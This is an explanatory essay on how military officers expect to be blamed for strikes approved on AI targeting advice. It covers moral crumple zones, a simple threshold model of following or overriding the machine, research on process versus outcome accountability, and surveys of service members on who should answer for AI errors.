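# Commanders' and operators' expectations of blame for AI-assisted military decisions

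## What blame means when a machine advises and an officer decides

An AI decision-support system is software that classifies, ranks or recommends and leaves the formal decision to a person. Armed forces use such systems to pick possible targets out of satellite images, intercepted signals and other data. During the 2026 war with Iran, AI tools flagged potential targets for American commanders, as Lyngaas reported for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. The person who approves a strike remains formally responsible for it, whatever the software recommended. Expected blame is the censure, discipline, prosecution or career damage that this person thinks others will impose if the decision turns out badly. It raises three separate questions: whether officers expect blame for bad machine advice, whether they are right to expect it, and whether the expectation changes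 how they treat the advice.

### One approval, two possible errors

MIT Technology Review's *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines* describes a hypothetical case in which a chatbot alerts a commander that satellites have spotted a truck entering a city block. The military has marked the block as a possible staging area for rocket launches. The software has already advised the artillery unit with the highest estimated "kill probability" to take aim and stand by. It lists no civilian buildings nearby, but notes that nobody has yet checked this manually. Drone video shows the truck backing into a narrow passage between two compounds. The chance to fire will soon pass, and the screen offers a single button to approve the order.

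This tempo is plausible. Lyngaas reports that Michael Kurilla, the retired general who ran the 2025 bombing campaign against Iran, said his command had built a system that could handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. That averages about one target every 86 seconds across the whole command, though we can't infer from it how long any one officer had to look.

The commander can err by ordering the strike when the advice is wrong and the truck belongs to a family moving house, or by holding off when the advice is right and the rockets are launched an hour later. Deference means acting on the machine's advice, whether or not the commander agrees with it, and override means acting against it. Devitt (2022) describes the same dilemma in a discussion of civilian harm caused by teams of humans and AI. When a recommendation departs from an expert's intuition, the expert must either follow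 it without necessarily knowing why or reject it and risk a worse result.

Two terms describe habitual versions of these errors. Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion means rejecting algorithmic advice when following it would be better. A single bad outcome is not evidence of either. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. An officer who cannot spot the ten bad ones makes the fewest errors by following all 100, so those ten errors are not a sign of bias. The officer does show automation bias if the drone video would have exposed seven of the ten and he or she never looked at it. Suppose instead that the officer rejects 20 recommendations on instinct, and only four of them were bad. The officer has rejected 16 good recommendations and followed six bad ones, making 22 errors instead of the ten that would have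 come from following every recommendation. This pattern is algorithm aversion, at least if both kinds of error are equally serious. Where a wrong strike kills civilians and a missed one does little harm, rejecting many good recommendations may be the better policy, so a high rate of override does not by itself establish aversion.

### Responsibility, accountability and expected blame

"Responsible" has several meanings, and people arguing about military AI often shift between them. Four of the meanings that Devitt takes from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI matter here. Causal responsibility concerns what brought an event about. In the truck case, that includes the commander's approval as well as the work of whoever marked the block as a staging area and whoever trained the software. Moral responsibility concerns who ought to answer for the event, and legal responsibility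 concerns who is liable for it. Role responsibility concerns whose duty it was to do something, such as checking for civilian buildings in the truck case.

On Devitt's account, a person deserves moral blame only if their act was a significant cause of the harm and was also faulty, whether by intention, recklessness or negligence. They must also have known the situation, been able to intervene and had real control over their decision. Someone whom others misinformed is not blameworthy unless they kept themselves from learning the truth. A commander who approves a strike because of a false but convincing display could therefore be causally responsible and hold the duty to decide, yet deserve little moral blame. In practice, others might not treat the commander that leniently.

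Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The duty exists before anything goes wrong, and a good explanation may satisfy it. Expected blame is a belief about the future, and it can be mistaken. An officer may fear a court martial that no prosecutor would pursue, or expect protection from superiors who will not give it.

Expected blame also differs from felt responsibility, which is how far a person regards an outcome as their own doing, whatever others may think or do. A drone operator might follow every procedure in a strike that kills a child. Even if lawyers clear the strike and the operator neither expects nor faces an inquiry, the operator may go on thinking "I did that". Devitt cites work by Enemark on this pattern, in which military personnel judge themselves by their own deeply held beliefs about right and wrong. Betraying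 those beliefs can injure them psychologically, even when others assure them that the killing was permissible.

An officer can also feel little responsibility and still expect blame. A duty officer approving the fortieth target of a shift, when software found the target and another cell supplied the coordinates, may feel like a clerk stamping forms. The same officer may still be quite sure whose name an investigator will find. Devitt notes that Palantir, a defence software contractor, markets its AI platform to militaries partly on the promise of a secure digital record of what operators and the AI do. An experiment that asks soldiers how responsible they felt therefore does not measure the punishment they expected, and the two could move in opposite directions.

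### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is the best-known account of misplaced blame in automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, Elish argues, the nearest human operator bears the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technological system. She built the idea on earlier work with Tim Hwang on the history of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots, and developed it by examining the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people.

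Three Mile Island is the most detailed example of the mechanism. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed. The backup pipes could not supply water because someone had left a valve closed after a routine test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed its position. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Believing that there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

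Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error. The presidential commission's report described systemic problems at the plant but also stated that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish objects that the focus on the operators' actions hid those of the control room's designers, the managers who had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the same pipe, and the regulators who paid little attention to valve maintenance. She does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

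In each of Elish's cases, the operator had little control over what the system did, or little of the information needed to use that control. The operator was also the most visible human at the moment of failure and had a formal duty to supervise. That duty is explicit in aviation. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that American regulations hold pilots legally responsible for an aircraft even while software is flying it, and that courts have consistently upheld this. An officer who approves machine-generated targets is in a very similar position, because the officer cannot inspect the model, has perhaps a minute to decide, and signs the approval.

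Elish's evidence is a few well-chosen accidents and the press coverage and official reports that followed them. It shows that operators can become crumple zones, but not how often they do, and it includes no measure of what the operators expected beforehand.

### The Uber test car

Elish opens with a crash in Arizona on 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. At the wheel was a safety driver whose job was to monitor the car's systems and take over in an emergency.

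According to Devitt, the software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian and kept changing its classification of her. It classed the object ahead as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, then switched back to "other" at 1.5 seconds, and its plan to steer around the object proved unworkable. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the driver grabbed the wheel at 0.02 seconds. Devitt says the driver had been on her mobile phone and would have seen Herzberg in time if she had been watching the road.

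Uber's decisions had made that lapse more likely. In 2017 the company cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which left the driver alone for hundreds of miles with a system that rarely made mistakes. It had also turned down the safety settings because frequent alerts distracted the drivers. Psychologists have known since early studies of British naval radar operators in the 1940s that people watching for rare events miss more of them as time passes. Devitt concludes that few people could have stayed as vigilant as the job required.

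When Elish wrote, the driver was the one who faced the threat of prison, on possible charges of vehicular manslaughter. Devitt states that a judge found the driver solely liable and that Uber bore no liability. But Devitt relies on a 2019 article and gives no charge, plea or sentence, so the statement is weak evidence of what the court decided.

The comparison with a military approval holds only partly, because the Uber safety driver had to act to stop the car, whereas a commander has to act for the strike to happen and so leaves clearer evidence of a deliberate choice. The driver was blamed for failing to step in when the machine was wrong, while the Three Mile Island operators were blamed for overriding a safety system that was right. The idea of a crumple zone doesn't imply that an operator can escape blame by always obeying the machine or by always distrusting it.

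### How a crumple zone differs from a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. For example, targeting software might fail in a way that no test could have revealed. If the commander had no reason to doubt it, the engineers were careful, and the generals who bought it had sound evidence that it worked, nobody meets the conditions for moral blame set out above. In a crumple zone, by contrast, somebody is blamed more than their control over the events justifies.

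The two ideas have opposite implications for expected blame. An officer who thinks that AI creates a gap might expect to escape blame for a bad strike, while one who thinks of the job as a crumple zone would expect to be blamed for other people's mistakes. Both ideas can be true of one event, since the lack of a better culprit may lead the public to blame the nearest human. Elish allows for this when she writes of operators filling gaps in accountability. But in both the Uber death and Three Mile Island, managers had made choices whose dangers they could have foreseen, so neither case was a pure gap, and a fair inquiry had people other than the operators to consider.

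### Who formally answers today

The law already assigns responsibility to people. Commanders must do what is feasible to minimise civilian casualties, whatever technology they use. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they are also liable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. That doctrine is hard to apply to software, which is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, but it does apply to a commander whose staff misuse a targeting system. A commander who personally approves a bad recommendation is responsible for their own conduct under the ordinary rules on attacks.

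The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets American policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires weapon systems with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The directive also incorporates ethical principles from 2020, under which personnel remain responsible for the use of AI. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the text does not make clear what an "appropriate" level of judgment is or who will determine it. An officer who reads the directive learns that they will answer for the decision, but little about how much checking would be enough.

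The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so software that only ranks targets for a human to consider may fall outside its detailed rules, even when the output leads directly to a strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the software-driven chain from detection to strike as itself a weapon system, and notes that this would require a new definition.

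The text may change soon, if it has not already. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which CSIS dates to 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the update deadline, which fell in early September 2026. The memorandum also says that commanders "shall remain responsible and accountable", but the obligations it refers to concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and it sets no rule about blame for strikes.

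Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions," and a Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command. The department's unpublished April 2026 targeting doctrine seems less consistent with these statements. It envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. An officer monitoring such a system would be rather like the Uber safety driver, with a duty to watch and little time to object.

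Formal responsibility does not mean automatic guilt, however. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into a mistaken strike, such as the one that hit an Iranian elementary school in February 2026, would try to determine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any AI output. Under that test, an officer who reasonably relied on advice that proved wrong has a defence. We cannot infer from the legal standard how far officers trust it to protect them.

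## How expected blame could push an officer to follow or override the machine

An officer who fears blame might follow the machine more readily because its advice offers an excuse, or less readily because following a computer's advice is a poor excuse for killing civilians. The direction of the effect depends on the blame asymmetry, which is the difference between the blame for following wrong advice and the blame for overriding right advice. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this, but it is not evidence of how officers behave.

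### A threshold for following advice

Suppose the machine gives a yes-or-no recommendation, such as "strike" or "hold fire". Let p be the officer's estimate of the probability that the machine is right. Let F be the blame the officer expects for following advice that proves wrong, and O the blame for overriding advice that proves right. Assume nobody blames the officer when the decision turns out well.

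Following goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so it carries an expected blame of (1 − p)F. Overriding goes wrong with probability p, so it carries pO. Following therefore carries less expected blame when (1 − p)F < pO, or:

p > F / (F + O)

If F and O are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and the officer does whatever seems more likely to be right. If F is 1 and O is 4, the threshold falls to 0.2. An officer who gives the machine only a 30 per cent chance of being right then expects 0.7 units of blame for following it and 1.2 for overriding it, and so follows advice he or she thinks is probably wrong. If F is 4 and O is 1, the threshold is 0.8, and even an officer who is 70 per cent sure the machine is right overrides it.

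The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to O, so doubling the punishment for every kind of error leaves it unchanged. A general promise to "hold people accountable" therefore does not by itself favour either following or overriding the machine.

Blame also depends on somebody discovering the mistake, so each penalty has to be multiplied by the chance of discovery. Suppose the machine recommends a strike and the two penalties are equal, but investigators would discover nine in ten wrongful strikes and only one in ten missed targets. The threshold is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.9. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) describes the same imbalance in the courts. A judge who jails a harmless defendant may escape scrutiny because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. Similarly, an officer who lets a truck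 drive away may never learn what it carried.

### Blame for the strike and blame for the override

Other people may care less about whether the officer followed the machine than about what the officer hit. Suppose a wrongful strike brings 9 units of expected blame and a missed target brings 1, whatever the machine advised. When the machine recommends a strike, the blame for wrongly following it (F) is 9 and the blame for wrongly overriding it (O) is 1, so the threshold for following is 0.9. When it recommends holding fire, F is 1 and O is 9, so the threshold is 0.1.

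Both thresholds follow from one rule, which is to strike only when at least 90 per cent sure that the target is genuine. The rule makes this officer seem suspicious of one kind of advice and almost blindly obedient to the other. Fear of blame has made the officer cautious about striking, but it has not changed his or her attitude to the machine.

When the penalty for an error depends on what the machine recommended, the recommendation itself influences the officer's choice. McLaughlin and Spiess built the closest formal model of this, with judges and doctors in mind. In their model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe and a risky action and suffers an extra loss for any error made by going against the recommendation. The table applies their idea to the strike example by adding 5 units of blame for each override that turns out to be wrong.

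| Machine's advice | F | O | Follow if the machine's chance of being right exceeds | Strike if the chance that the target is genuine exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hold fire | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Strike, with the extra penalty | 9 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hold fire, with the extra penalty | 1 | 14 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

The same extra penalty cuts the confidence an officer needs to carry out a recommended strike from 90 to 60 per cent, but raises the confidence needed to strike against advice to hold fire by only three points. An officer who is cautious about striking already requires high confidence, so that requirement can fall much further than it can rise.

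McLaughlin and Spiess show that people with such preferences follow recommendations too closely and make too little use of what they alone know. Their decisions can be worse than if they had received no advice. McLaughlin and Spiess also expect the extra penalty to be lopsided in practice, since a doctor who orders an unnecessary test against advice is unlikely to be sued. If an officer who refuses a recommended strike is similarly unlikely to be punished, the officer's threshold would stay closer to 0.9.

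### How far blame departs from harm

We can judge whether fear of blame does any damage by comparing the officer's threshold with the one the real harms would justify, which we get by putting harms in place of penalties in the same formula. Suppose a wrongful strike does three times as much harm as a missed target. An officer who cared only about harm would follow a recommendation to strike when p exceeded 0.75, whereas an officer facing the 9-to-1 penalties would follow it only when p exceeded 0.9.

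If a machine recommends 100 strikes, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, following them all produces 20 wrongful strikes and 60 units of harm, while refusing them all produces 80 missed targets and 80 units of harm. Refusing them all brings the officer 80 units of blame, and following them all brings 180. An officer who wants to avoid blame therefore refuses them all, which causes 20 more units of harm than following them would.

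Different chances of discovery could reverse the distortion. If only one wrongful strike in ten comes to light, perhaps because investigators cannot reach the site, the expected penalty for a wrongful strike falls from 9 to 0.9. If every missed target is discovered, because the rockets land on a friendly base, the threshold becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or about 0.47. The officer would then approve strikes at slightly less than even odds, far below the 0.75 that the harms justify. Fear of blame would cause no distortion if a wrongful strike did nine times the harm of a missed target and both always came to light, because blame would then match harm.

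### Acting and failing to act

There is some evidence that people blame a harmful action more than a harmful failure to act. In *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), Yeung, Yay and Feldman pooled 21 samples from 13 articles and found an overall difference of 0.45 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. Some tests suggested publication bias, though the effect remained after most corrections for it.

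This supports the assumption that a wrongful strike draws more blame than a missed target, but not a ratio as large as 9 to 1. In *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, a preliminary poster on the same project, Yeung, Yay and Feldman suggested that the difference may also shrink when someone has high responsibility for the person affected. An air-defence officer has a duty to protect, so one who lets a missile through could expect little leniency for having only failed to act.

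Sometimes failing to act is plainly the worse offence. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers cite Vice President Dick Cheney's reported position before the invasion of Iraq that even a 1 per cent chance of terrorists obtaining a nuclear weapon was too much. In the threshold model, acting on a 1 per cent chance makes sense only if a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

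What counts as an action also depends on how engineers set up the system. In the truck case from MIT Technology Review, the commander must press a button for the strike to happen. If the system instead fires unless a human stops it, vetoing a strike is an action and letting a wrongful one go ahead is an omission. If omissions still drew less blame than actions, F would fall for recommended strikes and O would rise, so the same officer with the same evidence would let more strikes through.

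### Four predictions about behaviour

Writers on AI and blame make different assumptions about F and O, and so they predict different behaviour.

One prediction is that the machine gives officers cover from blame, which lowers F. *Computer Says No* (2021), an analysis of algorithmic decision support in organisations, cites a laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl that, it reports, implied people can shift blame for bad outcomes more easily when they delegate a task to a machine than to another person. Later evidence on advice is less favourable to this prediction. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that following AI advice shifted slightly less perceived responsibility than following human advice, with no difference in punishment. Officers who all follow the same software could also reason like the forecasters Tetlock and Mellers describe,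 who herd towards the consensus on the theory that "they can't fire all of us".

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler warns of "moral insulation", in which confidence scores and validation steps separate commanders from the killing, so that they experience it as technically authorised rather than as their own act. This describes felt responsibility more than expected blame. But Filler also describes "moral car washing", in which senior leaders plead lack of knowledge or control, diluting their own responsibility and concentrating it on their subordinates. In that case the same tool would protect a general from blame (low F) and expose the operator to more of it (high F).

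The best field evidence for cover from blame comes from bail courts. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky judges who could already see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Lenient decisions in those cases rose by about 50 per cent. The policy also made judges consider predictions that some had previously ignored. After adjusting for this, Albright estimated that the recommendations alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases.

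Leniency exposes a judge to blame if the defendant commits another crime, so it resembles the commander's decision to strike. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation left judges with less to lose from visible mistakes, because some of the blame would go to whoever designed it. Her results fit this explanation, but she observed the judges' decisions, not the blame they expected. The judges may instead have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature wanted.

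A related prediction is that a logged override becomes a liability, which raises O. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy) quotes the legal scholar Harry Surden on a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant then commits a crime, critics can point to a precise number in the record that the judge chose to ignore. The paper also mentions a school therapist who told *The New Yorker* that potential liability would make him unlikely to go against an AI warning that a student might be suicidal. The paper's own survey experiments found no support for the idea that the public assigns blame this way, but a judge or therapist might still fear it. Military systems that record the AI's recommendation and the operator's action would expose operators in the same way.

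Overriding the system can be easier to defend than following it when its advice looks wrong to experts. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson gives the example of a system that recommends sending a tank into a town where doctrine calls for infantry on foot. A commander who rejects this advice can cite "accepted canons of military decision-making wisdom", while one who accepts it and loses the tank can cite only the system's general record. Expected blame for following the system should therefore be higher when its advice is strange than when it is conventional, which would discourage commanders from taking the recommendations that Simpson thinks could be most valuable.

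Simpson argues that a commander who uses an authorised system as directed does not deserve blame, and that the blame should move to the institutions that approved the system. But he recognises that institutions could instead shift blame onto individuals. He imagines an operator who must hold down a button while a defensive system engages 1,000 targets in five seconds, and notes that this would let the military hold an individual liable and avoid corporate responsibility.

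An officer who fears both kinds of error may avoid the tool. Suppose an unaided officer is right 70 per cent of the time and expects 2 units of blame for a mistake, so the expected blame per decision is 0.6. With the machine, the officer could be right 85 per cent of the time but would expect 5 units of blame for a mistake, which raises the expected blame to 0.75. The officer therefore leaves the machine off, even though it would halve errors. Because the officer is avoiding blame rather than doubting the machine's accuracy, evidence that it works well would not be enough to change the decision.

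Fear of blame could also make the officer more careful. *Computer Says No* states that people who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly and take in more information, which reduces automation bias. In the truck case, a more careful officer would look at the drone video before deciding. This kind of care changes p but not the threshold.

Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who are equally good at spotting countries that are building nuclear weapons. One tolerates many false alarms to avoid a miss, another does the reverse, and the third weighs both errors equally. Pressure that only moves an analyst from one of these policies to another trades one kind of error for the other. Overall performance improves only if the analyst gets better information or uses it better. An officer with a minute to decide and no access to the model's workings may have little chance to do either.

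### Judging the process or the outcome

Whether accountability makes people more careful seems to depend on what they have to account for. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large body of research to find out when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. Part of their answer is whether others judge how a person reached a decision (process accountability) or how the decision turned out (outcome accountability).

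*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) summarises experiments that mostly favour holding people accountable for their process rather than their outcomes. People who had to justify their methods searched for information more thoroughly, gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less inclined to keep investing in a failing course of action. One proposed explanation is that outcome accountability raises stress enough to make thinking rigid, while process accountability reassures people that a defensible procedure will protect them from blame.

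In the threshold model, an officer under pure process accountability who checked the video and recorded a sensible reason would expect no blame for either kind of error. The reasonableness test that Gary Corn described to CNN comes close to this. Under pure outcome accountability, the officer would still expect the blame represented by F and O, however carefully they worked.

However, the benefits may not carry over to a headquarters. Patil and colleagues point out that participants in most of these experiments did not know which methods their evaluators approved of, so they had to think of a defence that would satisfy anyone. Soldiers usually do know, and where an organisation prescribes a procedure, process accountability may just encourage people to follow it, even if it is defective. It would then favour deference if the procedure is to accept the software's output unless there is a documented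 reason not to, and caution if the procedure requires a second human source before every strike.

*Do the Right Thing* describes a similar pull among working professionals. In a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies, accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga's *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which process accountability led to better performance than outcome accountability on relatively simple judgements, but not on complex ones where the cues have to be read together. Deciding whether a truck, a passage and two compounds indicate a rocket team looks more like the complex kind.

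Organisations also have a motive to judge people by outcomes when luck plays a large part. Tetlock and Mellers note that in an unpredictable world analysts should prefer to be judged on their process, while the government may find it increasingly attractive to pass responsibility for mistakes down the chain of command. If officers think their superiors will do this, a formal promise to judge them on process won't lower the blame they expect.

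### Whether refusing a better tool is culpable

Filler argues that an officer who declines to use AI may still be morally at fault. If a more precise system could reasonably reduce civilian deaths, a commander who sticks with a familiar but less discriminating human process accepts avoidable harm "for the sake of moral safety". Simpson reaches a similar conclusion by comparing commanders with patients. A patient may refuse a better treatment because nobody can explain it, since the patient bears the risk. A commander imposes the risk on soldiers and civilians, so Simpson argues that the commander has a duty to follow the AI's recommendation when it is known to better achieve the objective and reduce the risk to them.

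The argument is strong if the tool is better and the commander has good reason to know it. Suppose that six in every 100 strikes planned by staff officers would kill civilians by mistake, compared with four in every 100 planned with the tool. A commander who refuses the tool only to avoid awkward questions is responsible for the two additional strikes in every 100 that kill civilians, even though nobody could identify the people the tool would have saved. The commander cannot assume that human judgement would make up the gap. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90 per cent of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

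A commander will find it harder than a bail court to know that the tool is better, because bail courts handle a steady stream of similar cases, whereas an enemy adapts. Simpson concedes that training gives a commander a track record for the system but cannot reproduce a real opponent. Filler's example compares a reliable human process with a "less proven" AI one, and elsewhere he writes that a simpler, more predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced but inscrutable one. His two claims are compatible only if the commander has evidence that the advanced system works in the conditions at hand. Without that evidence, refusing to use the system is ordinary prudence. Even with it, a duty to use the tool does not require the officer to follow every recommendation, because the officer may have seen something that is missing from the software's data. Ten per cent of the bail judges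 did not underperform the algorithm, which is a reminder that this can happen.

An officer who is culpable for not using an AI tool may also not expect blame, because few inquiries ask why an officer did not consult a piece of software, and nobody can see the lives it might have saved. This could change once the tool becomes standard. McLaughlin and Spiess note that doctors facing a malpractice claim must show that they did not deviate from accepted practice, and if using AI became accepted practice, a doctor who left it switched off would be deviating from it.

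### What the model leaves out

The officer in the model cares only about blame, but real officers have other motives. Conscience may stop an officer from approving a strike that no investigator would question. Loyalty may lead a commander to reject a plan that exposes one platoon to more danger, even if it lowers the risk to the whole force, while commitment to the mission may lead a commander to accept such a plan. Loss aversion can also look like fear of blame. McLaughlin and Spiess show that people who treat the recommendation as a reference point, and weigh losses against it more heavily than gains, behave exactly as if someone would punish them for wrongful overrides. Deference alone is therefore not evidence that an officer expects blame.

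Time pressure also weakens the model, because an officer with seconds to decide may never estimate p. Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer for AI, wrote for the Modern War Institute that commanders have less time to understand a system's logic as decisions speed up, and that an inexperienced leader may defer to the system more than a veteran would. If he is right, some of the deference that looks like self-protection comes from inexperience.

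## What service members say about who will answer for AI errors

The threshold model needs values for F, the blame an officer expects for following bad advice, and O, the blame an officer expects for overriding good advice. Asking officers is the most obvious way to get these values. Researchers have surveyed soldiers, cadets and defence staff about military AI and robots since at least 2007, but their questions about responsibility mostly concern who *should* answer for an error. Answers to those questions are judgements about fairness, whereas expected blame is a prediction about what other people will do. A lieutenant may think that the software's designer should answer for a bad strike and still be sure of being investigated first.

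Most of these surveys are about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own, so the answers may not apply to an officer who approves an AI system's recommendation.

### War-college officers and cadets in the United States

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the American military draws its generals and admirals. He reports the results in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026). In an earlier summary for the Modern War Institute, he put the sample at nearly 100 usable responses.

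Lushenko used a conjoint survey, in which respondents rate invented cases whose features a computer assigns at random. For example, an officer might read about some systems that are under international regulation and others that are not. Because all the other features vary by chance, a consistent gap between the two groups across many ratings must come from the regulation. The researcher can therefore estimate how much each feature matters without asking officers to explain their ratings.

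Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which US Army forces use a new AI technology against a peer adversary, and rated their trust in it. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. He varied nine features:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- the precision
- the degree of autonomy
- the number of civilians killed
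- the number of friendly troops saved
- the contribution to the mission
- the regulation (none, American or international)
- which other country had adopted the technology

None of the nine factors specified who would answer for a mistake. Regulation and autonomy come closest, because they determine whether outsiders set rules for the system and whether a human keeps some control over it. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, and American regulation raised it by about as much. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a system that shares control with a human. The highest level of civilian deaths had a much larger effect, lowering trust by 0.31.

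One of the officers who explained their ratings in their own words wrote that "for strike systems without a human to hold accountable" they would want precision above 95 per cent. This officer seems to treat accuracy as a partial substitute for accountability, but may want somebody to answer for a strike without expecting to be that person.

Officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI trusted the technology more, by 0.14, and Lushenko suggests that such approval may help shield commanders from blame when mistakes happen. He also expected international regulation to appeal to officers partly because it could spread accountability for civilian deaths. The survey did not test either idea. Officers reported their support for congressional approval after the scenarios, and Lushenko did not assign it at random as a feature. The result is also statistically significant only by a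 lenient standard (p < 0.10). The officers may simply care about legality. One of them wanted international oversight to ensure compliance with international law and did not mention protection from blame.

Trust is also a poor measure of expected blame. Lushenko defines it as deciding to use a technology because one thinks it will perform reliably. An officer could trust a system in this sense and still expect severe punishment on the rare occasion it failed. The officers also made no decisions in the scenarios, but rated a technology that other people were using.

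In November 2023 Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the war-college officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. The cadets also differ from senior officers in age, experience and familiarity with the technology, so their greater trust does not necessarily come from never having faced an inquiry. Lushenko cites a 2024 study he wrote with Sparrow, which found that service members do not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely. This preference does not show who they think would be blamed for a mistake.

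### Who should answer for a lethal error

In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin asked about responsibility more directly. Of the 430 people who completed their online survey in 2007, 127 reported military experience. Respondents rated how responsible each of several parties would be for a lethal error in war, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very significantly". They gave separate ratings for errors by a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control and an autonomous robot. The table gives the percentage of respondents with military experience who chose one of the top two ratings.

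| Party | Error by a soldier | Error by a robot under a soldier's control | Error by an autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 80 | 85 | Not asked |
| Higher-level military authorities | 64 | 60 | 71 |
| Politicians | 41 | 46 | 53 |
| Robot designer | Not asked | 35 | 72 |
| The robot itself | Not asked | 10 | 33 |

An AI decision-support system is closest to the middle case because a human still makes the decision, although the robot in the survey acted for the soldier rather than advising. Slightly more respondents held the soldier responsible with a robot than without one, a difference of about six people. The designer's share doubled only when the soldier was no longer in control.

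If officers today think the same way, someone who approves a bad recommendation can expect little sympathy from colleagues. Moshkina and Arkin removed the soldier from the list of parties when the system was autonomous, so their survey doesn't show how respondents would judge an operator who merely watches such a system, which is roughly the position the Uber safety driver was in.

These percentages are a rough guide at best. Moshkina and Arkin recruited volunteers largely through magazines, newsgroups and online discussion groups. Of the 234 robotics researchers in their sample, 27 per cent (about 63 people) also had military experience, and they made up roughly half of the "military" group. These respondents may have thought more about designers' responsibilities than most soldiers do.

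Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed a larger and more clearly military sample of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. The trainees rated how much each of 13 risks affected their willingness to deploy alongside robots. "Accountability issues" were important to 59.4 per cent and somewhat important to another 29.1 per cent. For loss of human control, the figures were 75.5 and 13 per cent. Each risk was at least somewhat important to 88.5 per cent of the trainees, but more of them rated loss of control as important. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that the trainees worried more about systems going rogue than about military accountability, which officers already have to consider.

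It is hard to know what the trainees understood by "accountability issues", because the survey records two different fears as the same answer. Some may have feared that no one could be held responsible for an AI error (a responsibility gap), and others that they would be blamed for errors they had little control over (a moral crumple zone).

Galliott and Wyatt (2021), in *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes*, give the wording of a more specific question, about who "should be held responsible" for an error by a system that can decide how to use force within predefined areas. Respondents ranked the candidates from 1, the most responsible, to 7, "somewhat responsible". In the question, the system was operating according to the manufacturer's instructions, so operator misuse is an unlikely explanation for the error.

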